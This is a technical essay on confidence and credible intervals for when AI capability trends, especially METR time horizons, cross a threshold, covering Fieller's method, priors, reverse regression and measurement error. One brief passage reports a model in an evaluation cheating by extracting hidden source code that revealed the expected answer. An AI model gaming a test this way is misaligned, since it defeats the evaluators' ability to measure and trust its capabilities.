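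As the theorem predicts, the penalised interval loses coverage as the trend weakens. For the same design as in the coverage table, it contains the true date in 97% of samples when the trend doubles every four months, 80% when it doubles once a year, and 46% when it doubles every five years. Most of the misses come from samples in which the fitted line slopes downward, which puts the whole interval in the past. The penalty does little harm when the slope is strong, but Fieller's interval is almost always finite then anyway.

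### Flat priors on the slope

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data are observed. The resulting posterior distribution assigns probabilities directly to crossing dates, and its middle 95% is a credible interval. This interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true date in 95% of repeated samples for every possible slope, so it can be finite without contradicting the theorem.

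A flat prior, which gives all slopes equal weight, doesn't make the interval finite here. With the scatter also treated as unknown, the data from the four models give a 5.1% probability that the true line is flat or falling. The probability that the trend has reached 128 hours is 82% by month 50 and 91% by month 100, and it never rises above 95%. If trends that never cross are counted as the latest crossings, the middle 95% of the posterior starts at month 15.2 and has no end. Fieller's method gives the same limits once crossings in the past are excluded. Treating the standard errors as known would cut the probability of a flat or falling line from 5.1% to 0.2%, and the interval would end at month 89.4.

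Ruling out zero and negative slopes while keeping a uniform prior on positive slopes gives a finite interval, from month 15 to month 136. But the late end depends on which quantity the prior is uniform over. A forecaster could just as naturally make it uniform over the logarithm of the doubling time, so that a doubling time between 5 and 10 months is as likely as one between 50 and 100. The posterior then has infinite total weight near a slope of zero, so no credible interval exists. The data can't settle which prior to use because they barely distinguish one very slow trend from another.

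*On some problems of Bayesian region construction with guaranteed coverages* cites work by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that some integrated likelihoods, which average over the other unknowns, never give improper intervals for a ratio of regression coefficients. If these intervals are also always finite, their minimum coverage is zero, as it is for any always-finite interval for this ratio.

### Informative priors, and where their late ends come from

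A prior that keeps the slope well away from zero gives a finite interval by assumption. Suppose a forecaster thinks before seeing the four models that the trend rises by about 0.20 doublings a month, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This implies a doubling time of about five months and makes one longer than ten months unlikely. With normal distributions, the posterior slope is an average of the prior's 0.20 and the data's 0.25, each weighted by one over its squared standard error. The weights are 400 for the prior and 134 for the data, so the prior has three quarters of the total weight. The posterior slope is 0.213 ± 0.043, and the credible interval for the crossing runs from month 27.2 to month 58.3.

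Combining this prior with only the average level of the four models, and not their slope, would have given an interval of about month 27 to month 72. Adding the slope therefore moved the late end about a year earlier and barely changed the early end. With the six models, the data would carry 58% of the weight.

Other priors would give very different answers, as this table shows. It treats the standard errors as known.

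| Prior for the slope | Posterior slope | 95% interval for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.138 ± 0.043 | month 34.9 to 134.2 |
| 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.213 ± 0.043 | month 27.2 to 58.3 |
| 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.287 ± 0.043 | month 22.6 to 38.5 |
| 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0.229 ± 0.065 | month 23.5 to 72.7 |
| flat | 0.250 ± 0.086 | month 20.7 to 89.4 |

Moving the centre of the prior on the slope from 0.30 to 0.10 moves the late end of the date interval by nearly eight years. Both priors are compatible with the data from the four models, which give a 95% interval for the slope of 0.08 to 0.42 even when the scatter is treated as known.

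### Should a forecaster assume that the slope is not near zero?

A good argument for the assumption is that the forecaster usually knows more than four data points can show. A few months of scores on a new benchmark may be consistent with no progress, but years of results on similar measures make that explanation unlikely. Ignoring those earlier results gives an infinite interval that doesn't describe what the forecaster thinks. Moss argues similarly about meta-analysis, where well-behaved confidence sets don't exist but well-behaved credible sets do. Effects in that field are known to be small, so Moss thinks uncontroversial priors are easy to find.

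A flat prior is also an assumption, and a strange one, because taken literally it makes a trend of between 10 and 11 doublings a month as plausible as one of between 0 and 1. Gelman (2015), in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities*, argues that such priors overstate both the probability of very large effects and the chance that an estimate from a small sample has the right sign. Gelman prefers Greenland and Poole's suggestion to limit the answers with real prior information. Using such information doesn't always shorten the interval. In epidemiology, Gelman's example, most effects are close to zero, and a similar prior on slopes would raise the probability of a flat trend above 5.1%.

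However, the assumption can rule out the possibility the forecaster most needs to test. Dufour warns that restrictions of this kind can exclude plausible explanations of the data and that nobody should take them for granted. Whether AI progress will slow down is an open question, and a prior centred on past growth assumes much of the answer before the data are in. Past trends are also weak evidence about a new benchmark with different tasks. If the forecaster took the prior from a longer series that includes the same four models, those models count twice and the interval is too narrow.

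The credible interval's coverage can be very low when the prior is wrong. With the prior of 0.20 ± 0.05, the four-model design, known standard errors and an exact distance, the interval contains the true crossing date in more than 99.9% of samples if the true slope is 0.20. Coverage falls to 68% if the true slope is 0.10 (a doubling time of ten months), 10% if it is 0.05 (20 months) and 1% if it is 0.02. Coverage averages 95% only over slopes drawn from the prior, so a reader who doubts the prior has no reason to expect 95% coverage.

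To defend a finite interval from four models, a forecaster therefore has to defend the prior. Printing the intervals for two or three different priors next to Fieller's set shows readers how much of the late end comes from the data.

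## Is the target a fixed level or the next observed model?

Every interval so far has treated the threshold as an exact number, 7 on the log2 scale. In the calibration problem statisticians first studied, the level was a noisy measurement. Parker, Vining and colleagues describe a typical case at NASA in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*. Engineers set the controls of a scaled-down test aircraft to precisely known angles, record a sensor's electrical signal at each one, and fit a line of signal against angle. In flight they see only the signal and use the line to estimate the angle.

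The in-flight signal has its own measurement error, just as the laboratory signals did. A forecaster's 128-hour threshold has none, because the forecaster chose it instead of measuring it.

Greenwell and Schubert Kabban work through both kinds of problem. In their crystal-growing example, they estimate when the average weight reaches a specified 8 grams, a problem statisticians sometimes call regulation. In another, they use 32 water samples with known arsenic content to estimate the true content of a new sample from a cheap field test that reads 3.0 micrograms per millilitre. The estimate is 2.93, with a 90% interval from 2.60 to 3.26. The AI equivalent of this second problem is estimating the release date of a particular future model that scores 128 hours.

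### Adding the new model's own error

Suppose a seventh model scores exactly 7 and was released on an unknown date x. Its score is the height of the true line at x plus an error of its own, with the same standard deviation σ as the other models' errors. The gap between its score and the fitted line, y0 − ȳ − b(x − x̄), now has three independent sources of error: the new model, the average of the old ones, and the slope. Its variance is

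σ²(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx).

For a fixed threshold, the first term is missing. The rest of Fieller's argument is unchanged. With u again standing for the months since the mean release date, the six-model inequality becomes

0.0484u² − 3.0625u + 34.93 ≤ 0.

Only the last number differs from the fixed-threshold version, where it was 37.15. The roots are 14.9 and 48.3, so the interval runs from month 22.4 to month 55.8, compared with month 23.9 to month 54.4 for the line itself. Since g is the same, the interval has no late end in the same cases.

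On a chart, the new interval runs between the dates where the threshold crosses the edges of the prediction band, rather than those of the confidence band around the line. The prediction band is wider because it also allows for a new model's scatter.

The two intervals are so close because nearly all the uncertainty at a distant date comes from the slope. At month 32, the three terms in the variance are 1 for the new model, 0.17 for the average and 3.81 for the slope. At the late end of the interval the slope's term is almost 15. Close to the data, the slope matters much less and the new model's error dominates:

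| Threshold | Estimated crossing | 95% interval, fixed level | 95% interval, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 hours (the average of the data) | month 7.5 | 4.7 to 10.3 | 0.2 to 14.8 |
| 4 hours | month 12 | 9.4 to 17.2 | 5.5 to 21.1 |
| 8 hours | month 16 | 12.6 to 24.4 | 9.5 to 27.5 |
| 128 hours | month 32 | 23.9 to 54.4 | 22.4 to 55.8 |
| 1,024 hours | month 44 | 32.1 to 77.2 | 31.1 to 78.2 |

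In the first row, the interval for a new model is 2.6 times as long as the one for the line. In the last row, it is only 4% longer. Using the wrong formula is therefore a serious mistake for a threshold that models are just reaching, but it makes little difference for one that is years away.

Repeating the measurement shrinks the extra term. If a laboratory runs the arsenic test three times on the same sample and averages the readings, the 1 becomes 1/3. The term approaches zero as the number of readings grows, so a fixed threshold behaves like the average of infinitely many readings.

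The 95% also means something slightly different for a new model. NIST's *Single-Use Calibration Intervals* explains that the 95% applies to repeated experiments in which each set of calibration data is used for only one new reading. If a forecaster uses the same six-model line to date twenty later models, all twenty intervals share the line's error. If the line is much too steep, most of the intervals will miss the true dates.

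### Which variable should be on the left?

The classical estimate of x comes from regressing y on x and solving the fitted line for x. An apparently simpler method is to regress x on y and read off the estimate directly. For the six models, the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) is 39.375 and the sum of (y − ȳ)² is 10.996, so this reverse regression has a slope of 3.58 months per doubling. Its estimated crossing is month 7.5 + 3.58 × 6.125 = 29.4, which is 2.6 months earlier than the classical estimate.

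Many writers call the x-on-y method "inverse" regression, but Parker and colleagues use "inverse" for the classical method and call the x-on-y method "reverse" regression, which is the less ambiguous name.

Eisenhart (1939), in *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods and Their Use*, favoured the classical approach. According to Muhammad (1987), in *Linear Statistical Calibration*, Eisenhart was the first to discuss the problem and argued that "the fitting should be done in terms of deviations which actually represent error". When an experimenter sets x exactly and measures y with noise, the errors are vertical, so least squares should minimise the vertical deviations. Reverse regression minimises the horizontal deviations, as though y were exact and x contained the error.

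The same reasoning applies to AI trends. Forecasters know each model's release date, and the scatter is in the horizons. The scatter is no reason to think that a model with a 1.9-hour horizon was due in some month and came out late.

*Linear Calibration* (McClelland, 1967) shows that the reverse slope is r²/b, where r is the correlation between x and y. For the six models r² is 0.895, so the reverse method multiplies the classical wait of 24.5 months by 0.895. Because r² can't exceed 1, the reverse estimate is never further from the mean release date than the classical one, and it gets closer to that mean as the trend gets noisier.

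As the trend gets shallower, with the six models' release dates, scatter and average level held fixed, the classical crossing date moves later without limit. The reverse estimate also moves later at first, reaching month 43 at a slope of about 0.086 doublings a month, but then moves back towards the data. For a completely flat trend it is month 7.5, the middle of a period in which no model came near the threshold.

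The reverse estimate also depends on how widely the release dates are spread. The four-model and six-model lines have the same slope and reach the threshold at almost the same time, month 31.8 and month 32. But adding the two models, which were on trend, moves the reverse estimate from month 26.6 to month 29.4.

Muhammad describes Aitchison and Dunsmore's distinction between designed calibration, where the experimenter picks the x values, and natural calibration, where they arise in the same way as future ones will. In the natural case x is random too, and Muhammad considers it reasonable to regress either variable on the other. This offers one defence of reverse regression for release dates, since companies choose them and might hold back a model until it scores well. But the defence only works if the unknown date comes from the same population as the dates in the data, and a crossing 17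 months after the last model does not.

### Krutchkoff's simulation

The classical method went largely unchallenged until R. G. Krutchkoff published *Classical and Inverse Regression Methods of Calibration* in 1967. He simulated many calibration experiments, estimated known values of x by both methods, and compared their mean squared errors (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value). *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) reports that the reverse method had the smaller error throughout. Krutchkoff wrote that his conclusion "opens more questions than it settles".

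McClelland, Krutchkoff's master's student, repeated the comparison with intervals. He simulated data from a line with a slope of 0.5 and a scatter of 0.1. Each simulated experiment took ten readings at x = 0 and ten at x = 1, then estimated x from new readings at six true values between 0 and 1. He put intervals of the same length around the classical and reverse estimates and counted how often each contained the true value over 10,000 repetitions. At a nominal level of 95%, the classical interval contained it about 95% of the time and the reverse interval about 97%. At a nominal level of 60% and a slope of only 0.25, the rates in the middle of the range were about 61% for the classical interval and 81% for the reverse.

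These gains come from where McClelland put the true values. All of them lay between 0 and 1, and the reverse method pulls every estimate towards the centre of the data at 0.5. This usually helps a noisy estimate when the truth is near the centre, but a crossing date far beyond the last model is not.

Williams (1969) objected to comparing the methods by mean squared error. The classical estimate has infinite variance and therefore infinite mean squared error, so any method with a finite error must beat it on that measure. *Approaches to Inverse Linear Regression* (Avenhaus, Höpfinger and Jewell, 1980) summarises his further result that, when the scatter and the sign of the slope are known, the only unbiased estimator of x has infinite variance. Williams concluded that finite variance was no great merit.

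Parker and colleagues think the infinite variance is irrelevant for real instruments, whose slopes can be a hundred standard errors from zero. It is harder to dismiss for AI trends, because the six-model slope is 5.8 standard errors from zero and the four-model slope is 2.9.

Other critics accepted the criterion but found that the reverse method's advantage was narrow. Berkson and Halperin showed that in large samples it does better only when the true x is close to the mean of the data, and by Muhammad's account Halperin called this region trivially small. The region is wider for smaller samples. McKeon (1985), in *Statistical Calibration Theory*, puts it at about two standard deviations of the calibration data on either side of their mean. For the six models, that covers roughly month −4 to month 19, well short of month 32. Krutchkoff himself looked at extrapolation in 1969 and found that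 each method was better in some cases.

Two of the criticisms apply directly to thresholds. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) found that the reverse method's advantage holds only for small samples and shrinks when there is more than one reading of y. Berkson showed that, in large samples with enough repeated readings, the classical estimate has the smaller error everywhere except at the mean. A fixed threshold is equivalent to the limit of infinitely many readings, so the reverse method loses much of its advantage there.

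Berkson also showed that the reverse estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it can converge on the wrong value however much data there is. Suppose the true line crosses 128 hours in month 32 and thousands of models come out in the same 15 months, spread as the six are. The classical estimate would converge on month 32 and the reverse estimate on month 28.3. Releases over a longer period would reduce this error because they raise r².

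With only six models, the two estimates are biased in opposite directions. Parker and colleagues derive approximate formulas for these biases and show that both grow in proportion to the distance from the mean of the data. If the fitted line and scatter were the true ones, the classical estimate would on average be about 0.7 months too late and the reverse estimate 3.1 months too early.

Their simulations also provide the best evidence for the reverse method. With six calibration points and enough scatter to put the slope only four standard errors from zero, the reverse intervals at the ends of the calibration range were on average less than half as long as the delta-method intervals, and both kinds contained the true value about 95% of the time. Again, every true value lay inside the calibration range.

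Fox wrote in 1991 that the controversy over the classical and reverse methods was largely resolved, but Jensen and Ramirez (2013) called it unresolved. Centner, Massart and de Jong (1998), in *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration*, recommended the reverse method to analytical chemists and found that its advantage grows as measurements become less precise. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical* (1996) proved, for calibration with several responses, that neither method always has the smaller error. Chemists normally interpolate, so their preference for the reverse method gives little reason to use it for a date beyond the data.

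### The prior inside the reverse estimate

Hoadley (1970) gave the intercept, the slope and the logarithm of the scatter flat priors, then looked for a prior on x that would make the reverse estimate the Bayesian answer. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this prior as a Student-t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom, centred on the mean of the observed x values and scaled to their spread. Reverse regression therefore amounts to assuming, before seeing the new reading, that its x is probably somewhere among the old ones.

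That is often a sensible belief about an instrument. Engineers calibrate a gauge over the range of pressures they expect to measure, so the next pressure probably lies in that range.

This prior is close to absurd for a crossing date. With six models, it has three degrees of freedom, a centre at month 7.5 and a scale of 7.8 months. It gives a 50% chance that the trend had reached 128 hours by month 7.5 and an 80% chance by month 15, when the best model in the data had a horizon of under nine hours. It also gives a 20% chance that the crossing came before the first model and less than a 3% chance that it comes after month 32. Forecasters extend a trend line because the threshold lies beyond the data, so this prior contradicts the reason for the forecast.

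The prior affects the interval even more than it affects the estimate. Hoadley's 95% posterior interval runs from month 17.4 to month 41.5, the same interval that a standard regression program gives for the x-on-y fit. The classical interval for a new model ends 14 months later, at month 55.8. Much of the shorter interval's apparent precision comes from assuming that the date is near the middle of the data.

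Muhammad shows that both estimates are special cases of a weighted average of the classical estimate and a prior mean for x. A prior mean of month 7.5, with a variance close to that of the observed dates, gives the classical estimate a weight of 89.5% and the prior mean a weight of 10.5%. The weighted average of month 32 and month 7.5 is then month 29.4, which is the reverse estimate. The classical estimate corresponds to a prior with infinite variance. Muhammad calls that unrealistic too, especially because it suggests a need to extrapolate.

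His objection is a good one for instruments, where analysts can avoid extrapolating. Forecasters have to extrapolate, and a very wide prior at least doesn't pull the date back towards models that have already missed the threshold. Someone with real information about the date can include it in the average by stating a centre and spread that readers can dispute. The result then depends on how good that information is, as it does with priors on the slope.

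### Three dates that a forecast can mean

"AI reaches 128 hours in month 32" can mean that the trend line reaches the threshold, that a particular later model scores above it, or that any model scores above it for the first time. The third is usually what counts as reaching 128 hours, both to the public and under the wording of most forecasting questions.

A model's chance of exceeding the threshold depends on how far the line is from the threshold when the model is released, relative to the scatter around the line. In the example, the residual standard deviation is 0.54 doublings and the line rises 0.25 doublings a month, so a model one standard deviation above the line is about 2.1 months ahead of the trend. If the fitted line were exactly right, a model would have an 18% chance of exceeding 128 hours if released in month 30, 50% in month 32, and 82% in month 34. Allowing for error in the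 line as well raises the month-30 figure to about 34%, because the true line may already be higher than the fitted one.

The date when a model first exceeds the threshold also depends on how often models come out, because each release is another draw from the scatter around the fitted line and only one has to land high enough. This table assumes that the fitted line is exact and that the errors are independent and normal.

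| Releases | Median date of the first model above 128 hours |
|---|---|
| one every three months | month 33 |
| one a month | month 31 |
| four a month | month 29.8 |
| ten a month | month 28.8 |

With one model every three months, scatter does not make the median date of the first success any earlier, because the trend line crosses the threshold between two releases and the next release comes in month 33. With four models a month, the first success typically comes about two months before the line crosses, and with ten a month, about three months before.

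The head start is longer when the trend is slower. One residual standard deviation equals 4.1 months of progress at the low end of the slope's confidence interval (0.131 doublings a month) and 1.5 months at the high end (0.369). Scatter therefore shifts the late end of a forecast earlier by more months than the early end. Both shifts are small compared with the error in the fitted line, but for a threshold that models are about to reach, the choice of which event to forecast can matter more than the error in the slope.

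Two things shorten the head start. Models that share training methods or attempt the same tasks tend to fall on the same side of the trend line, so ten of them provide fewer than ten independent chances to reach the threshold early. If the forecaster fitted the line only to models that set a record at release, the line already describes the leaders, so adding a further head start would partly double-count their luck.

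The source of the scatter also matters. If models really differ by half a doubling, the first one above the threshold is a capable model that arrived early. If the scatter is mostly measurement error, the first model to score above 128 hours may well have a shorter true horizon.

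## Is a model's measured time horizon itself a crossing point?

A model's measured time horizon is itself a crossing point. For each AI model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve falls to one half, much as a crossing date is calculated from a fitted trend. Each horizon on METR's chart therefore has its own interval, which can be lopsided for the same reason as a crossing date's, and errors in the horizons carry over into a trend line fitted through them.

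### Task length as a dose

Drug testers do the same calculation. They give groups of animals different doses, count how many respond, fit an S-shaped curve of response against the logarithm of the dose, and report the dose at which half the animals would respond. Fieller's interval is standard for this median dose. In a time-horizon measurement, task length corresponds to the dose and failure corresponds to the response.

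METR uses a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. With L for the log2 of the task's length in hours of human time,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βL,

where p is the probability of success. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the curve crosses one half where α − βL = 0. The log2 horizon is α/β, an intercept divided by a slope, and Nguyen and Fithian write it the same way.

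Suppose an invented model has α = 1.2 and β = 0.4, with independent standard errors of 0.25 and 0.10. Its log2 horizon is 3, which is 8 hours. Fieller's method keeps every length at which the fitted log-odds are within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(1.2 − 0.4L)² ≤ 1.96²(0.25² + 0.10²L²).

The multiplier is 1.96 rather than a Student-t value because the probability of a pass determines the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so there is no separate variance to estimate. Collecting terms gives 0.1216L² − 0.96L + 1.200 ≤ 0, with roots at 1.56 and 6.34. The 95% interval for the horizon therefore runs from 2.9 to 81 hours.

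g is 0.24, close to the 0.226 of the six-model trend. On the log scale, the interval extends 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 3.3 above it, and converting to hours stretches the upper side further. The delta method gives 2.1 to 30 hours. If the standard error of β were 0.21, the interval would have no upper end, because the results would be consistent with a success rate that doesn't fall with task length.

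Most of the upper tail comes from error in the slope, β. If β were known to be exactly 0.4, the interval would run from 3.4 to 19 hours. The errors in α and β are independent only if the tasks that inform the curve centre on L = 0, or one hour, which would put the 8-hour horizon three doublings beyond the centre. The length at which this model succeeds 80% of the time is much closer to the centre, at 43 minutes, with an interval from 14 minutes to 1.8 hours. The upper limit of that interval is about 7 times the lower one, compared with about 28 times for the 50% horizon.

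### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR doesn't use Fieller's formula for its published intervals, and the plain standard errors of a logistic regression would be too small to use in it. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and the eight results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information about a model than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

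METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the horizon. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each repetition draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. It recomputes the weights, which reduce the influence of each task in a large family. Then it refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

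Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original time-horizon paper, explained for METR in January 2026 that 2.5% of randomly drawn task suites would be hard enough to give an estimate below the lower limit. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

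The upper tail is long because the suite has few long tasks. If the invented model's true success rate on eight-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its horizon would be about 16 hours, twice as long. If the estimate used only 14 long tasks, each scored as solved or not, the standard error of a 50% success rate would be 13 percentage points, and with 31 tasks it would be 9 points.

The shortage of long tasks also explains why the upper tail is longer. When a resample includes the long tasks that a model can solve, the fitted curve may still be above one half at the longest task. It then crosses one half beyond the data, where there are no failures to limit the estimate. When a resample includes mostly failures on long tasks, the curve crosses among the shorter tasks, which are plentiful in the suite.

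Early in 2026, METR in effect tested this explanation by adding tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

The table gives 95% intervals from the larger suite. The first four rows predate a correction made in March 2026, and the last row comes after it.

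| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Lower limit: divide by | Upper limit: multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

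For GPT-4 and o3, the interval is close to symmetric on a log scale because the suite has tasks much longer and much shorter than their horizons. The interval becomes lopsided as models approach the end of the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 and reports that the model solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, leaving only five it never solved.

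No task in that suite takes longer than 30 hours. METR attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November comes from newer, harder tasks.

Because the bootstrap only resamples tasks, it also can't show how far the horizon would move if evaluators scored cheating attempts differently. In a predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

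### A flattened slope, and other curves

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026, then revised it to 11 hours 59 minutes by fixing a mistake that Alexander Barry describes in a March 2026 study for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The fitting program had subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve flatter. A strong model's horizon is longer than most of the tasks that inform its curve, so a flatter curve crosses one half at a longer task length. The penalty shortened the horizons of weak models, because those lie below most of the tasks. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

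That is small compared with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the penalty biased the measured time horizons of all the strongest models in the same direction, which steepened the trend.

Barry also tried other shapes of curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. To show the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its performance strictly better, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

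Alternatives included curves with a ceiling on reliability, curves with thicker tails, and smoothers that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable choices varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most choices lowered the 50% horizon but kept it inside the published interval. But when Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes were outside METR's original 95% intervals.

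Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it. The logistic curve with one common slope for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian used the common-slope curve as their baseline, and it beat the separate-slope version on 11 of their 12 measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more error through noise than it removes.

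When all the models are assumed to share one slope β, every model's results help to estimate it. Its standard error shrinks, g falls, and the interval's upper tail shortens, as it did when the invented model's slope was treated as known. The shorter interval is justified only if the models have about the same slope. Good average prediction supports that assumption but doesn't prove it for the newest model, which has the fewest informative tasks.

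A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon more than the fitted curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry dropped those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were legitimate.

### Errors in the human times

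The human task times used to calculate a horizon are estimates, but METR fits its curve as if they were exact. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Random error in task length flattens the fitted curve, as random error in x flattens any regression line. The longest task times are also likely to be overestimates, because the largest values in noisy data usually are.

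The noise can't be removed from the data, so Barry estimated its effect with SIMEX, which refits the curve to data sets with increasing amounts of extra noise, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that relationship back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the common slope, the reduction was only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two curves nearly agreed after the adjustment. The adjustment is itself an extrapolation, and Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. On the noisier data, one of the smoothers sometimes never fell to 50%, so it had no crossing to report.

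In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times in the estimates of the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left these attempts out of its averages because, according to Kwa, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Barry's adjustments mostly lower the horizons of recent models, while counting failed attempts raises them, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

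The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error common to all the human times, such as one caused by an easy batch of tasks, shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. In the six-model example, that would move the crossing 4.8 months earlier or later.

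Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which METR's curve ignores. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are therefore about ten times too long. This too is mainly a shift in level, and Moss found that it changed timelines by no more than about a year. He also warned that his intervals were too narrow because he treated the human times as known.

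An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the chart would understate growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR for it. The slope did change when METR added and revised tasks for its new suite. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

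### A trend through points of unequal quality

Ordinary least squares gives every model the same weight, although the newest horizon may be much less certain than the others. If the error of the last of the six invented models has twice the standard deviation of the rest, the fitted slope is still right on average, but its usual standard error is about a fifth too small. This is because the formula averages the scatter over all six models, while the noisiest one is at the end of the record, where it has the most influence on the slope.

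Weighted least squares gives each model a weight w proportional to one over its error variance, here 1 for the first five and 1/4 for the last. Fieller's method keeps its form:

(D − bu)² ≤ q²s²(1/W + u²/Sxx).

W is the sum of the weights and replaces n, except in the n − 2 degrees of freedom used for s² and the multiplier q. The means, the slope and Sxx are weighted, s² is the weighted sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, and D and u are distances from the weighted means. The definition of g does not change.

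| | Equal weights | Last model weighted 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (doublings a month) | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| g | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Estimated crossing | month 32.0 | month 34.9 |
| 95% Fieller interval | month 23.9 to 54.4 | month 24.3 to 73.3 |

Giving the last model less weight moves the late end of the interval 19 months later and the early end by less than half a month. The estimate moves because that model was above the trend line, and the interval lengthens because the other models span a shorter period.

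The method is exact only if the forecaster knows the relative variances, and published intervals are a poor guide to them. Dividing an interval's width in doublings by 3.92 gives a rough standard error, which is 0.37 for o3 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. Weights based on these errors alone would count o3 more than six times as heavily as Opus 4.6. But models also differ from the trend for real reasons, such as a better training method. If that scatter has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the total variances differ by a factor of only 2.9.

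The intervals also depend on the estimates. When chance makes a strong model's success curve too flat, its estimated horizon is too long and its interval too wide. Weighting models with wider intervals less therefore gives less weight to overestimates than to underestimates, which biases the trend towards slower growth.

Equal weights, by contrast, let one exaggerated horizon at the end of the record tilt the line. A flat curve can exaggerate a horizon by more than a steep one can understate it, so errors in the newest horizons are skewed upwards. Doubling the last horizon in the six-model example moves the crossing 4.5 months earlier. With so few models and such skewed errors, the Student-t distribution is also only a rough guide.

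Weights also don't account for errors that all the models share because they are measured on the same tasks. METR's interval for the post-2023 doubling time, 107 to 161 days, does account for these errors, because its bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and attempts. But the bootstrap keeps the list of models fixed, so the interval leaves out the scatter between models that the regression's residuals measure. Fieller's interval from the trend line includes that scatter but not the shared errors.

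## How wide are the published intervals for AI crossing dates, and what do they assume?

The best-known published crossing date for an AI trend is Kwa and colleagues' 2025 estimate of when AI would reach a one-month time horizon. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Measurements from November 2026 point to 2027, before that interval begins. The interval allowed for error in fitting a straight line, but not for the possibility that the trend would speed up.

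### A one-month horizon, seen from 2025

Kwa and colleagues defined one month as 167 working hours, since people can't work around the clock. That is 7.4 on the log2 scale, slightly above the 128-hour threshold in the invented examples. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn a job and start producing value. They also cited Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform experts who have a month to work would beat people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

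A short calculation gives almost the same date. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, eight doublings take about four and a half years, so the trend reaches 167 hours in mid-2029.

Kwa and colleagues built the interval by randomly altering the data 10,000 times for each source of noise, refitting the trend each time and recording the date it reached 167 hours. They resampled the tasks, the models' repeated attempts and the models themselves. They also tried ten combinations of settings for weighting tasks and fitting success curves, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor to simulate noise in the human times. For each source, they charted the middle 50% and the middle 80% of the resulting dates.

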